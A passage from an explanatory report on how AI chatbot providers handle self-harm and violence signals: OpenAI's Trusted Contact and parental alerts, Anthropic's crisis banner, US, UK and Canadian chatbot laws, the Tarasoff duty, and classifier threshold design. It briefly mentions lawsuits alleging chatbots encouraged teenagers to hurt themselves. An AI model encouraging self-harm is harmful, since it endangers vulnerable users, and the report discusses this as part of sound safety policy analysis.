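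Some users fit neither track. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive 24 hours a day. This person has threatened nobody and doesn't want to die, but could easily die or kill someone else on the road. OpenAI said ChatGPT might miss the danger, and planned an update so that it would explain the risk and recommend rest.

#### Suicide risk and the police

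In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and this is probably still true for adults. In its April 2026 community safety post, OpenAI mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others, and neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier statement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* also quotes him as saying that alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent. The August statement is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how OpenAI would respond to a suicidal 15-year-old.

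An adult who posts a goodbye message on Facebook may get a visit from emergency services, but the same adult would get a helpline number after typing it to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Privacy explains part of the difference, since a Facebook post has already told the user's friends, while a ChatGPT user may have chosen a chatbot to avoid telling anyone. However, the ChatGPT user may also have nobody checking on them, unlike the Facebook user.

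### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's answer for adults is to alert someone they have chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that began to roll out in May. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
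3. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification.

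The message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and includes a request that the contact check in and a link to advice on difficult conversations. It doesn't quote the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

This is a careful design. The user agrees to it while well, learns about a possible alert before it goes out, and has a chance to make the call personally. Human review should also stop many false alarms from reaching a frightened relative. However, the warning in the third step may cause someone who doesn't want anyone to know to stop writing. Users can also remove their contact at any time, presumably even during the hour when reviewers are reading the case.

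OpenAI's one-hour target is quick for human review of private conversations but slow for someone who is about to act, so ChatGPT still has to offer a crisis line in the meantime. OpenAI gives no figures on how often it meets the target.

A rough calculation shows why it matters for staffing that the feature is optional. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so if that rate still holds, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week, or nearly 9,000 an hour. If 1% of them had named a contact, reviewers would face about 90 cases an hour. A trained team could manage that, but reviewing all 9,000 would need something more like a national call centre.

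The feature can't help people who have nobody to name, and isolation is itself a reason to worry about someone. The alert could also go to the person causing the danger. A woman might name her husband as her contact in January and tell ChatGPT in June that he hits her. A reviewer who saw only "serious self-harm concern: notify" could send him the alert. The reviewer also needs to check the conversation for harm by other people, which is one more reason to record that risk separately.

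### Alerts to parents

In September 2025, OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents who link their account to a teenager's. If its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the parents may get an email, text or notification with only the information they need to support their child. They can't read the conversations. In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, and said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

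*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026, suggests that the alerts often fail. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a teenager's statements are.

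Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but the result is lopsided enough to be some evidence. If each account had had a one-in-five chance of producing an alert, all thirteen would have produced no alerts only about 5% of the time. That calculation treats the accounts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same testers ran them. The accounts with a longer history also differed from the new ones in ways other than age, so the test doesn't prove what made the difference.

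Some of the silence may have innocent explanations. OpenAI says alerts are for "rare cases", so it may have deliberately set a high threshold to avoid alarming parents over a bad evening. Human reviewers might also have recognised a new account with scripted messages as a test. But real teenagers also open new accounts in a crisis, and a system that can't tell them from testers will miss some of them.

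Using history is sensible. Peart and colleagues found that assistants often miss signs of risk when they are scattered through a conversation, and an alert system that looked across weeks could catch signs that don't show in a single chat. But requiring a history would be a mistake, because an explicit statement of suicidal intent should be enough to trigger an alert on the first evening. A slower build-up of signs should be a second way to trigger the same alert.

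The institute also tested ChatGPT's own responses, running the same plan before and after the August launch, with more than 4,000 prompts. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought necessary across the mental health conditions it tested. These missed referrals make the missing alerts worse, because a teenager whose parents aren't alerted has only the referral left.

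A third problem affects teenagers who sign up as adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their activity and the topics they discuss. But over many days of testing, the institute's adult-registered accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it to teenagers for now. Technology companies pay part of the institute's costs, and OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists Common Sense Media among the organisations it works with. Neither tie gave the institute an obvious reason to be harsh. The most practical harm it identifies is that a parent who has linked the accounts and hears nothing may falsely assume that nothing is wrong.

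### Penalties that come with help

Some newer measures punish a user and offer help at the same time, so the company doesn't have to treat the person as only a rule-breaker or only someone at risk.

#### Telling parents about a ban

Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, the parent first sees a notice of an "important update" about the child's account, with a link to a longer message saying that OpenAI deactivated the account for breaking the rules on violence. OpenAI developed the alert with Moonshot, a company that works to prevent online violence, and introduced it five months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

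If a platform only bans a troubled teenager, the teenager has one less place to talk and nobody else knows why. An alert sent with the ban lets at least one adult ask the teenager about it. OpenAI has also tried to keep ordinary teenage talk from triggering these alerts. In a July 2026 update to *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of its announcement of parental controls, OpenAI says the alerts are not meant for fiction, gaming, news, politics, general anger or abstract questions.

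Distress can trigger the self-harm alert without any rule-breaking, but the violence alert depends on a sanction. If a boy writes about hurting his classmates and reviewers decide that his messages fall just short of warranting a ban, his parents aren't alerted, though he may need an adult's attention just as much. Constantin reports that OpenAI is working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, which would narrow this gap.

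Parents can also make things worse. When alerted that their child broke the rules on violence, an angry or violent parent may add their own punishment. The self-harm alert is more clearly a request for support. Parents would be more likely to respond as OpenAI wants if the ban notice suggested how to talk to the child before naming the offence.

#### Warnings about child abuse material

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes the warnings OpenAI announced in November 2026 for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. Each warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the person towards help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, then to closure of the account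 or a report to the authorities.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the measures as a way to "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". The help is mainly meant to protect children by getting the user to stop before going further. It may also protect the user, because people under investigation for these offences have a high risk of suicide.

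OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs a confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour. It also consulted Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher who had independently evaluated messages meant to deter offenders. Such messages may work better than a silent ban, after which a user can open another account. Learning at that moment that their behaviour is illegal, and that a confidential service exists, gives the user a reason to do something else. No one yet knows whether people behave the same way with a chatbot, and OpenAI's measure is only weeks old.

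The gradual penalties also do less harm when a flag is wrong, since a day's pause is easier to undo than a permanent ban. Some flags will be wrong. At the same time, OpenAI released an image classifier for the same kind of material, and it estimates that the new tool would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing one while finding about as many abusive images. A video company that tested it, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other three may not all have been innocent, but a flag alone clearly shouldn't decide whether to ban a user.

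The most worrying false positive is a victim, such as the 15-year-old who shows a chatbot the image that a blackmailer is threatening to publish. If a filter mistook this for an attempt to find abusive material, the child could receive a warning written for offenders and lose the conversation and a day's access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses sexual exploitation or abuse. That guidance will matter most if companies apply it before the offender warning appears.

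### Anthropic's banner

Anthropic introduced its self-harm classifier and banner for Claude in December 2025. The banner lets the user chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find local services. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts.

The banner doesn't accuse the user of anything or notify anyone else, so Anthropic can show it to a novelist or a worried friend, as the first section described, without a reviewer approving each one. But because nobody else is notified, the banner does less for a person in serious danger, who can ignore it and keep typing if they have decided not to call a helpline. Trusted Contact is designed for that person, but it works only if they set it up earlier. As an intermediate step, the Ash app monitors the chatbot's replies more closely after showing a banner.

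Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a chat with a persistently abusive user, but Anthropic instructs them not to if the user may be at imminent risk of hurting themselves or others. Crisis line workers similarly ask an abusive caller about safety before hanging up. OpenAI, which can now end chats with users who fixate on violence, will need a similar rule because some of those users will also be suicidal.

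Age is a weak point in Anthropic's approach. Claude is for adults, and if a user says they are under 18, a classifier flags the account for review and Anthropic disables it after confirming that the user is a minor. A 16-year-old who writes "I'm in year 11 and I hurt myself again" could get a helpline banner for mentioning self-harm and then lose the account for mentioning their school year. The age rule is reasonable, since Claude has no parental alerts or teen version. But the closure notice should include the same helplines as the banner and, ideally, acknowledge that the person had asked for help.

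### Google, Meta's chatbots and Character.AI

In April 2026, Google redesigned the crisis notice in its Gemini chatbot. When a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, the user can call, text or chat with a crisis line in one step. The option stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, so it doesn't scroll out of sight after a few replies as helpline messages in chatbots do.

Meta and Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, have relied more on keeping teenagers away from risky conversations. In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources instead. In January 2026, it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after parents sued it over their children's deaths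 and injuries.

These restrictions prevent a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to hurt themselves, which is a serious danger and the main allegation in several lawsuits. They do little for a teenager who is already in trouble. A chatbot that won't discuss self-harm may respond to "Tell me how to hide it" and "I want to stop" in nearly the same way, by giving a phone number and changing the subject. The second user has broken no rule, and a good listener would want to hear more.

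### The tracks by company

The table covers the four companies whose rules and responses appear above in enough detail to compare.

| Company | What can lead to enforcement | What can lead to help | Who reviews | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Planning or threatening violence; seeking child abuse material | Signs of self-harm or suicidal intent | Trained staff for violence cases and for alerts to contacts or parents; the model offers helplines by itself | A ban with a right of appeal, or a 24-hour pause with a warning and specialist support; for self-harm, a supportive reply, a helpline and notice of a possible alert to a trusted contact |
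| Anthropic (Claude) | Promoting self-harm or asking for methods; being under 18 | Possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction | A classifier alone for the banner; a further review before closing a minor's account | A refusal, warning, suspension or ban; for possible risk, a banner with helplines |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Promoting self-harm; graphic images of it | Posts that suggest suicidal intent; repeated searches by a supervised teenager | Specially trained reviewers for urgent posts | Removal or a warning screen; for possible risk, support material and sometimes a visit from emergency services |
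| TikTok | Promoting self-harm or sharing a plan for it | Signs of distress or immediate danger | Automated systems alone for 86% of self-harm decisions in the EU data | Removal of the post; for possible risk, support resources and sometimes contact from emergency services |

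## What does the law require in each case?

An American company that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service must report it. If the company reads a message from an adult who plans suicide that night, federal law allows but doesn't require it to contact the police. In California, it may also have to show the person a crisis line. Unlike the duty to report illegal material, this duty depends on the condition of the person writing.

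### Duties that arise from an act

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and enticing a minor into sexual activity. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The statute doesn't require providers to search for the material.

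The duty to report applies whatever the uploader's reasons. If a 15-year-old shows a chatbot the image a blackmailer is threatening to publish, the provider must report it just as it would if the blackmailer had uploaded it. But the provider has wide discretion over what the report includes, and can explain that the uploader seems to be the victim. The reporting duty also does not require the provider to close the child's account.

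Since January 2024, Britain's Online Safety Act has made it a crime to send or publish something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, if the sender intends that effect. The maximum sentence is five years. In England and Wales, "serious" means grievous bodily harm, though several lesser injuries can add up to it. Someone who writes about their own injuries without meaning to encourage anyone commits no offence. The Law Commission, which proposed the crime, wanted a high threshold partly to avoid prosecuting vulnerable people for sharing their experiences.

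The offence became a "priority" offence in January 2026, so platforms must assess the risk of it and take proportionate steps to keep such content away from users. Before treating a post as illegal, a platform needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including intent. A classifier that detects only a post's topic can't provide those grounds. Platforms also have separate duties to protect children from content that promotes self-harm, whatever its author intended. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so it fits private conversations with a chatbot poorly.

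### Permission to disclose in an emergency

The US Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages. One exception lets them disclose them to a government body if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to "any person" requires it without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide risk as well as threats to others. OpenAI's practice of referring threats to others but generally not suicide risk is therefore its own choice.

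It isn't settled how far this act applies to conversations with a chatbot. Where it applies, its emergency exception allows disclosure only to government bodies, so an alert to a friend, like Trusted Contact, would have to rely on the user's consent.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. It defines them as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this definition may cover general assistants and tutors as well as apps built for companionship.

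An operator may let the chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Users don't have to break a rule to get the notice, and the law doesn't penalize them for what they wrote.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The statute doesn't define the phrase, name a scale or set an accuracy target. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable and universally validated method for predicting self-harm or suicide outside clinical settings. The Columbia scale is supported by plenty of evidence, but it comes from asking people questions. An operator that scores users' messages instead would need separate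 evidence for that method.

#### What operators must count

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The only number they must include is how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They don't have to report how many people received a referral, how many were in danger, or how many cases the system missed.

If one user sees the notice forty times, that counts as forty referrals. A notice shown by mistake to a novelist counts too. If about one in seventeen flags is correct, as with the Verily filter in the first section, 17,000 referrals would include about 1,000 correct ones, which might come from a few hundred people. An operator with a much worse classifier could report a higher number and look more caring.

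According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and how many times a chatbot brought the subject up. It would also have required regular independent audits. A later version replaced the two counts with the number of referrals, which is less useful. Det ​ection counts would have had the same problem with false alarms, but regulators could at least have compared them with referrals to see how often a detected user got no help.

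The report must also describe protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users". "Remove" makes sense for posts on a platform, but it is an odd word for a private chat, where deleting a message doesn't remove the thought behind it. The report must also cover protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation", which a cautious lawyer could read as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing the subject at all. This reporting section is carelessly worded, but the duty to keep a protocol concerns harmful content, so a supportive reply should be allowed.

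### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, published on Public.Law, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm, and a referral to crisis services. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the possible penalty at $15,000 a day. The law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*.

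By June 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) found that they shared the same basic structure. Four of the newer laws differ in what triggers the protocol.

| State | What the user expresses | What else the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent | Evidence-based detection, and further help if the user continues after a referral |
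| Washington | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Measures to stop the chatbot from describing or encouraging self-harm |
| Connecticut | A risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence | Evidence-based detection |
| Rhode Island | Possible suicidal thoughts, self-harm or physical harm to others | A yearly count of "safety protocol activations" |

Oregon's law comes closest to clinical practice because it requires more than a helpline notice. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, operators must use clinical best practices to decide what further help to provide, though the law doesn't define that help. Oregon's and Washington's laws both take effect in January 2027.

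Rhode Island and Connecticut use one protocol for users in danger and users who may endanger others. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026), a version that legislators later amended, gives both groups the same crisis referral, and the Assembly's account of the final bill describes the same approach. Someone who writes that they will kill a former partner would get a referral to a crisis line, which might calm them down, but the protocol as described does nothing to warn the partner. A parent horrified by thoughts of hurting their baby could also set off the protocol, since the bill's trigger is "possible" harm. Connecticut's trigger is narrower, covering expressions "clearly showing a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, according to a bill summary in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

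### Adam's Law

California's second chatbot law, named after Adam Raine, protects children and sets a higher threshold than SB 243 for its strongest measures. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), those measures apply when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The crisis provisions take effect in July 2027.

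When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm from a child, the California statute requires the operator to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but an operator that offers only the crisis line complies at this stage. If the operator later learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

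An operator shouldn't alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. OpenAI's public description of Trusted Contact includes no such exception. To apply the exception properly, the operator has to know whether the child has described violence at home, so a single self-harm score isn't enough. The operator must also tell the child about the alert.

Once an operator has sent such an alert or learned of serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete the child's account while it holds them. The rule preserves evidence for families, but it doesn't clearly prevent a suspension, because an operator can lock a child out without deleting anything.

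The final trigger is much narrower than the one in an earlier draft described in the California Legislature's analysis. That draft required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a "substantial risk" of any covered harm. It would have reached more children whose danger was building slowly, but also produced many more alerts about children who were safe.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect others

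In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who decides, or should have decided, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. People usually call this a "duty to warn", but the duty the court imposed was broader.

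The 1976 duty arose from the danger a patient posed, which is a condition rather than an act. California later narrowed the duty by statute, so therapists are liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The trigger is now closer to an act. Laws in other states vary, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend Tarasoff to make a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a suicidal patient's parents. The psychiatrist still owed the patient competent treatment. A chatbot company that took on only the Tarasoff duty would have to protect a user's possible victim, but would not have to warn a suicidal user's family or treat the user.

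#### Extending the duty to AI companies

One reason to extend the duty to warn to AI companies is that if trained staff have read a specific threat against a named person, the company may be the only one able to warn her. It is hard to see why she should have to depend on the company's goodwill. Another reason is that users confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in California claims OpenAI should have alerted law enforcement to warning signs in a user's conversations. If courts accepted that argument, companies would have such a duty without any new statute.

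One argument against giving AI companies a similar duty is that the court based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with a patient, whom the therapist can question, see again and treat. A company whose classifier has flagged three messages has much less information. A duty to act on whatever the company should have noticed would in effect require it to scan everyone's conversations. But a company could avoid a duty based only on actual knowledge by reviewing fewer conversations.

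The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. Comparisons between states can't rule out other causes, and chatbot users may behave differently, but the estimate gives some reason to doubt that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

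It seems defensible to require a company to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person once a trained reviewer finds a serious threat against that person. This narrow duty would leave most frightened or angry users alone, but it might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI's reviewers said they saw no credible and imminent planning. A law broad enough to require a report in that case would have to apply to weaker evidence, so companies would report many more people who would never hurt anyone.

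#### Canada's proposal

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill four months after the shooting. The chatbot sections of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require operators to tell a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Operators would also have to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. That is far more than OpenAI disclosed about its 200 referrals. But these sections don't create a duty to warn, and a company with no criteria could report that it had none.

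The bill applies the same crisis rule to users who may harm themselves and users who may harm others. If a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct them to a suitable crisis service where a person is available. Requiring an available person is an improvement on a phone number that nobody answers. But the chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses a passing wish to be dead as well as one who is planning a murder, and cutting off the conversation could make the first user feel rejected. The word "interrupt" may allow the chatbot to resume the conversation afterwards, and regulations could clarify this.

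Regulations could also add measures, conceivably including calls to the police, for the same situations. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press couldn't tell whether he meant this bill or something new.

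### Separate judgements or more flags?

SB 243 gives companies a reason to flag too much. It lets someone injured by an operator's violation of the law sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it doesn't make an unnecessary crisis notice a violation. Companies will probably respond by lowering their thresholds, since each extra notice costs them almost nothing.

More notices need not lead to more punishment, because SB 243 doesn't require operators to suspend anyone or to record a disclosure as an offence. The danger is that a company will build one sensitive detector to comply with the law and then also use its flags for enforcement, which the law doesn't forbid. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

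Adam's Law has the opposite effect, because an operator that wants to alert parents must judge how imminent the danger is and whether the parent is part of it. The operator could avoid much of that work by choosing the crisis-line option for every child. Hanson argues that inferring a user's mental state may create protected health data under privacy laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. That could discourage companies from recording risk separately, even where doing so would prevent wrongful bans.

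A rise in California's referral counts could come from better detection, looser thresholds or more people in distress, so the counts won't show which pressure is stronger. The audits under Adam's Law may be more informative, because auditors must describe how operators tested their safeguards. The first audits are due by January 2029, and until 2032 only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must have them.

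## How can a classifier be built and tested to answer both questions?

To separate rule-breaking from risk, a developer has to collect labels for both, train the classifier to predict both, and choose a response to each. Researchers have tried most of these steps, though usually in separate projects.

### Five fields in place of one category

Five fields are enough for most of the cases that a merged category confuses:

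- **Request or act:** what the user asks for or does, and whether the service's rules forbid it.
- **Who may be harmed:** the user, someone else, both or nobody.
- **User's role:** actor (the person who does or would do the harm), victim or worried third party.
- **Severity:** how grave the harm could be.
- **Imminence:** whether the danger is past, ongoing or about to happen.

Only the first field depends on the service's rules, so a company that changes a rule has to relabel that field, but the rest of the data stays valid. The fields for role and for who may be harmed distinguish an actor who may harm themselves and needs help from one who may harm someone else and may need to be stopped.

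| Message | Request or act | Who may be harmed | User's role | Severity | Imminence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I hurt myself again last night and nobody knows." | Discloses self-injury (allowed) | User | Actor | Serious | Ongoing |
| 2. "I hurt myself again last night. Tell me how to hide it from my mum." | Asks for help hiding self-injury (forbidden) | User | Actor | Serious | Ongoing |
| 3. "If she leaves me I'll kill her and then myself." | Threatens someone (forbidden) | Partner and user | Actor | Life-threatening | Unclear |
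| 4. "My stepdad hit me again. He gets home at six." | Discloses abuse (allowed) | User | Victim | Serious | Within hours |
| 5. "My friend says she wants to die. What do I say to her?" | Asks for advice (allowed) | Friend | Worried third party | Life-threatening | Unclear |

Messages 1 and 2 differ only in the first field. Message 3 needs two values for who may be harmed, which many schemes don't allow. For example, when a message in MindGuard's training data showed both dangers, Farinhas and colleagues labeled only the more urgent one. That makes it simpler to choose a response but leaves the other danger unrecorded.

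*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of AI assistants that work from first-person video, already labels who is harmed separately from the type of harm. Its 2,902 examples combine four possible targets with six types of harm, such as physical, financial and sexual. *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a study of harmful chat dialogue, labels whether a speaker endorses, rejects or reports an idea, treats it as hypothetical, or leaves their view unclear. This would help with quotation. If a user pasted in a text from a violent ex, it would count as "reported".

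Policy staff are best placed to label the first field, and clinicians the other four. They should work separately at first, because a clinician who has seen the label "forbidden" may judge the user's risk differently. One model can then learn to predict all five fields. Its training data should include many pairs like messages 1 and 2, so that the model can't do well by detecting the topic alone.

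### Routing on two tracks

The routing rule can then consider enforcement and protection separately, and either or both can lead to a response.

| Message | Enforcement | Protective response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-injury | None | Supportive reply and helpline; human review if the danger seems close |
| 2. Self-injury and a forbidden request | Refuse to help hide it, without penalising the account | Same as for message 1 |
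| 3. Threat to a partner, with suicidal intent | Urgent human review; possible suspension and police report | Supportive reply and crisis line; any police report mentions the suicide risk |
| 4. Abuse by a stepfather | None | Child protection services and an emergency number; no alert to a parent until a reviewer has checked that it is safe |
| 5. Suicidal friend | None | Advice on talking to her and a helpline she can use |

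Neither track should be able to cancel the other. A high distress score mustn't stop the review of the threat in message 3, and the refusal in message 2 mustn't end the conversation. The company also shouldn't count refusals like the one in message 2 towards a ban. Otherwise, a teenager who kept asking for help hiding injuries would eventually lose the account.

When both tracks lead to a response, one reviewer should see all the labels. If the account must be suspended, the reviewer can then arrange help for the user first.

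### Why one score can't serve two responses

Suppose *p* is the probability that a response is right for a user. If the company acts, it does an amount of good *B* when it is right and an amount of harm *C* when it is wrong. On average, acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. There, *B* is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and *C* is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one.

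A helpline notice may save the life of a user at risk and does little harm if the user isn't at risk. If *C* is 1 and *B* is 199, the company should show the notice whenever the probability that the user is at risk is above 1/200, or 0.5%. For a suspension, *C* and *B* might both be 50, so the company should suspend a user only when the probability of a serious violation is above 50%.

These values are invented, and only the ratio between them matters. The helpline ratio means the company would accept up to 199 unnecessary notices to reach one person who needs one. The suspension ratio is probably too harsh, since it assumes that a wrongful suspension does only as much harm as a justified one does good. If it did nine times as much harm, the threshold would be 90%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also allow for people who weigh benefits and harms differently. A company and a user it has wrongly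 suspended would probably choose very different values.

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. If a classifier gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.05, about 50 of them should be real cases. This requirement is called calibration, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, complain that research on suicide prediction almost entirely overlooks it. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.005 without checking calibration may get far more or far fewer notices than intended.

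A merged score creates a problem that no threshold can solve. The table uses invented probabilities to compare a user who wants followers with the person who disclosed self-injury. The merged score is the higher of each user's two probabilities.

| Message | Violation | User at risk | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a post that makes self-harm look glamorous. I need followers." | 90% | 5% | 90% |
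| "I hurt myself again last night and nobody knows." | 2% | 90% | 90% |

With separate scores, only the first user, who wants followers, exceeds the 50% threshold for suspension. Both users exceed the 0.5% threshold for a helpline notice, which is fine because the first user may be unwell too. With the merged score, any threshold that suspends the first user also suspends the second.

### When very few users are at risk

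OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is a reasonable starting point for estimating the share of users at risk. The true share is probably higher, because that figure leaves out people who only hint at suicide and people being hurt by someone else.

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, so it finds 90% of users at risk, and 99% specificity, so it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

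| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier is very good. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a review of 35 studies on predicting suicide. All had a high risk of bias or fell short of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. Predicting a suicide is harder than recognising a plea for help, but 99% specificity is still a demanding target.

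Finding the last 150 users at risk would raise the share of correct flags only to 13%, while cutting false alarms to one in a thousand users would raise it to 57%. A developer who wants more reliable flags should therefore reduce false alarms first, as long as this doesn't cause the classifier to miss many more people at risk.

A classifier's flags are less likely to be right when a smaller share of users is at risk. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to look for missed cases in conversations from the mental health app Ash. The model had flagged 11 of the 600 random conversations that clinicians read, and 6 of those flags (55%) were right. About 1% of Ash conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the model were equally accurate among users of whom only 0.15% were at risk, about 15% of its flags would be right.

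#### Whether 12% is good enough

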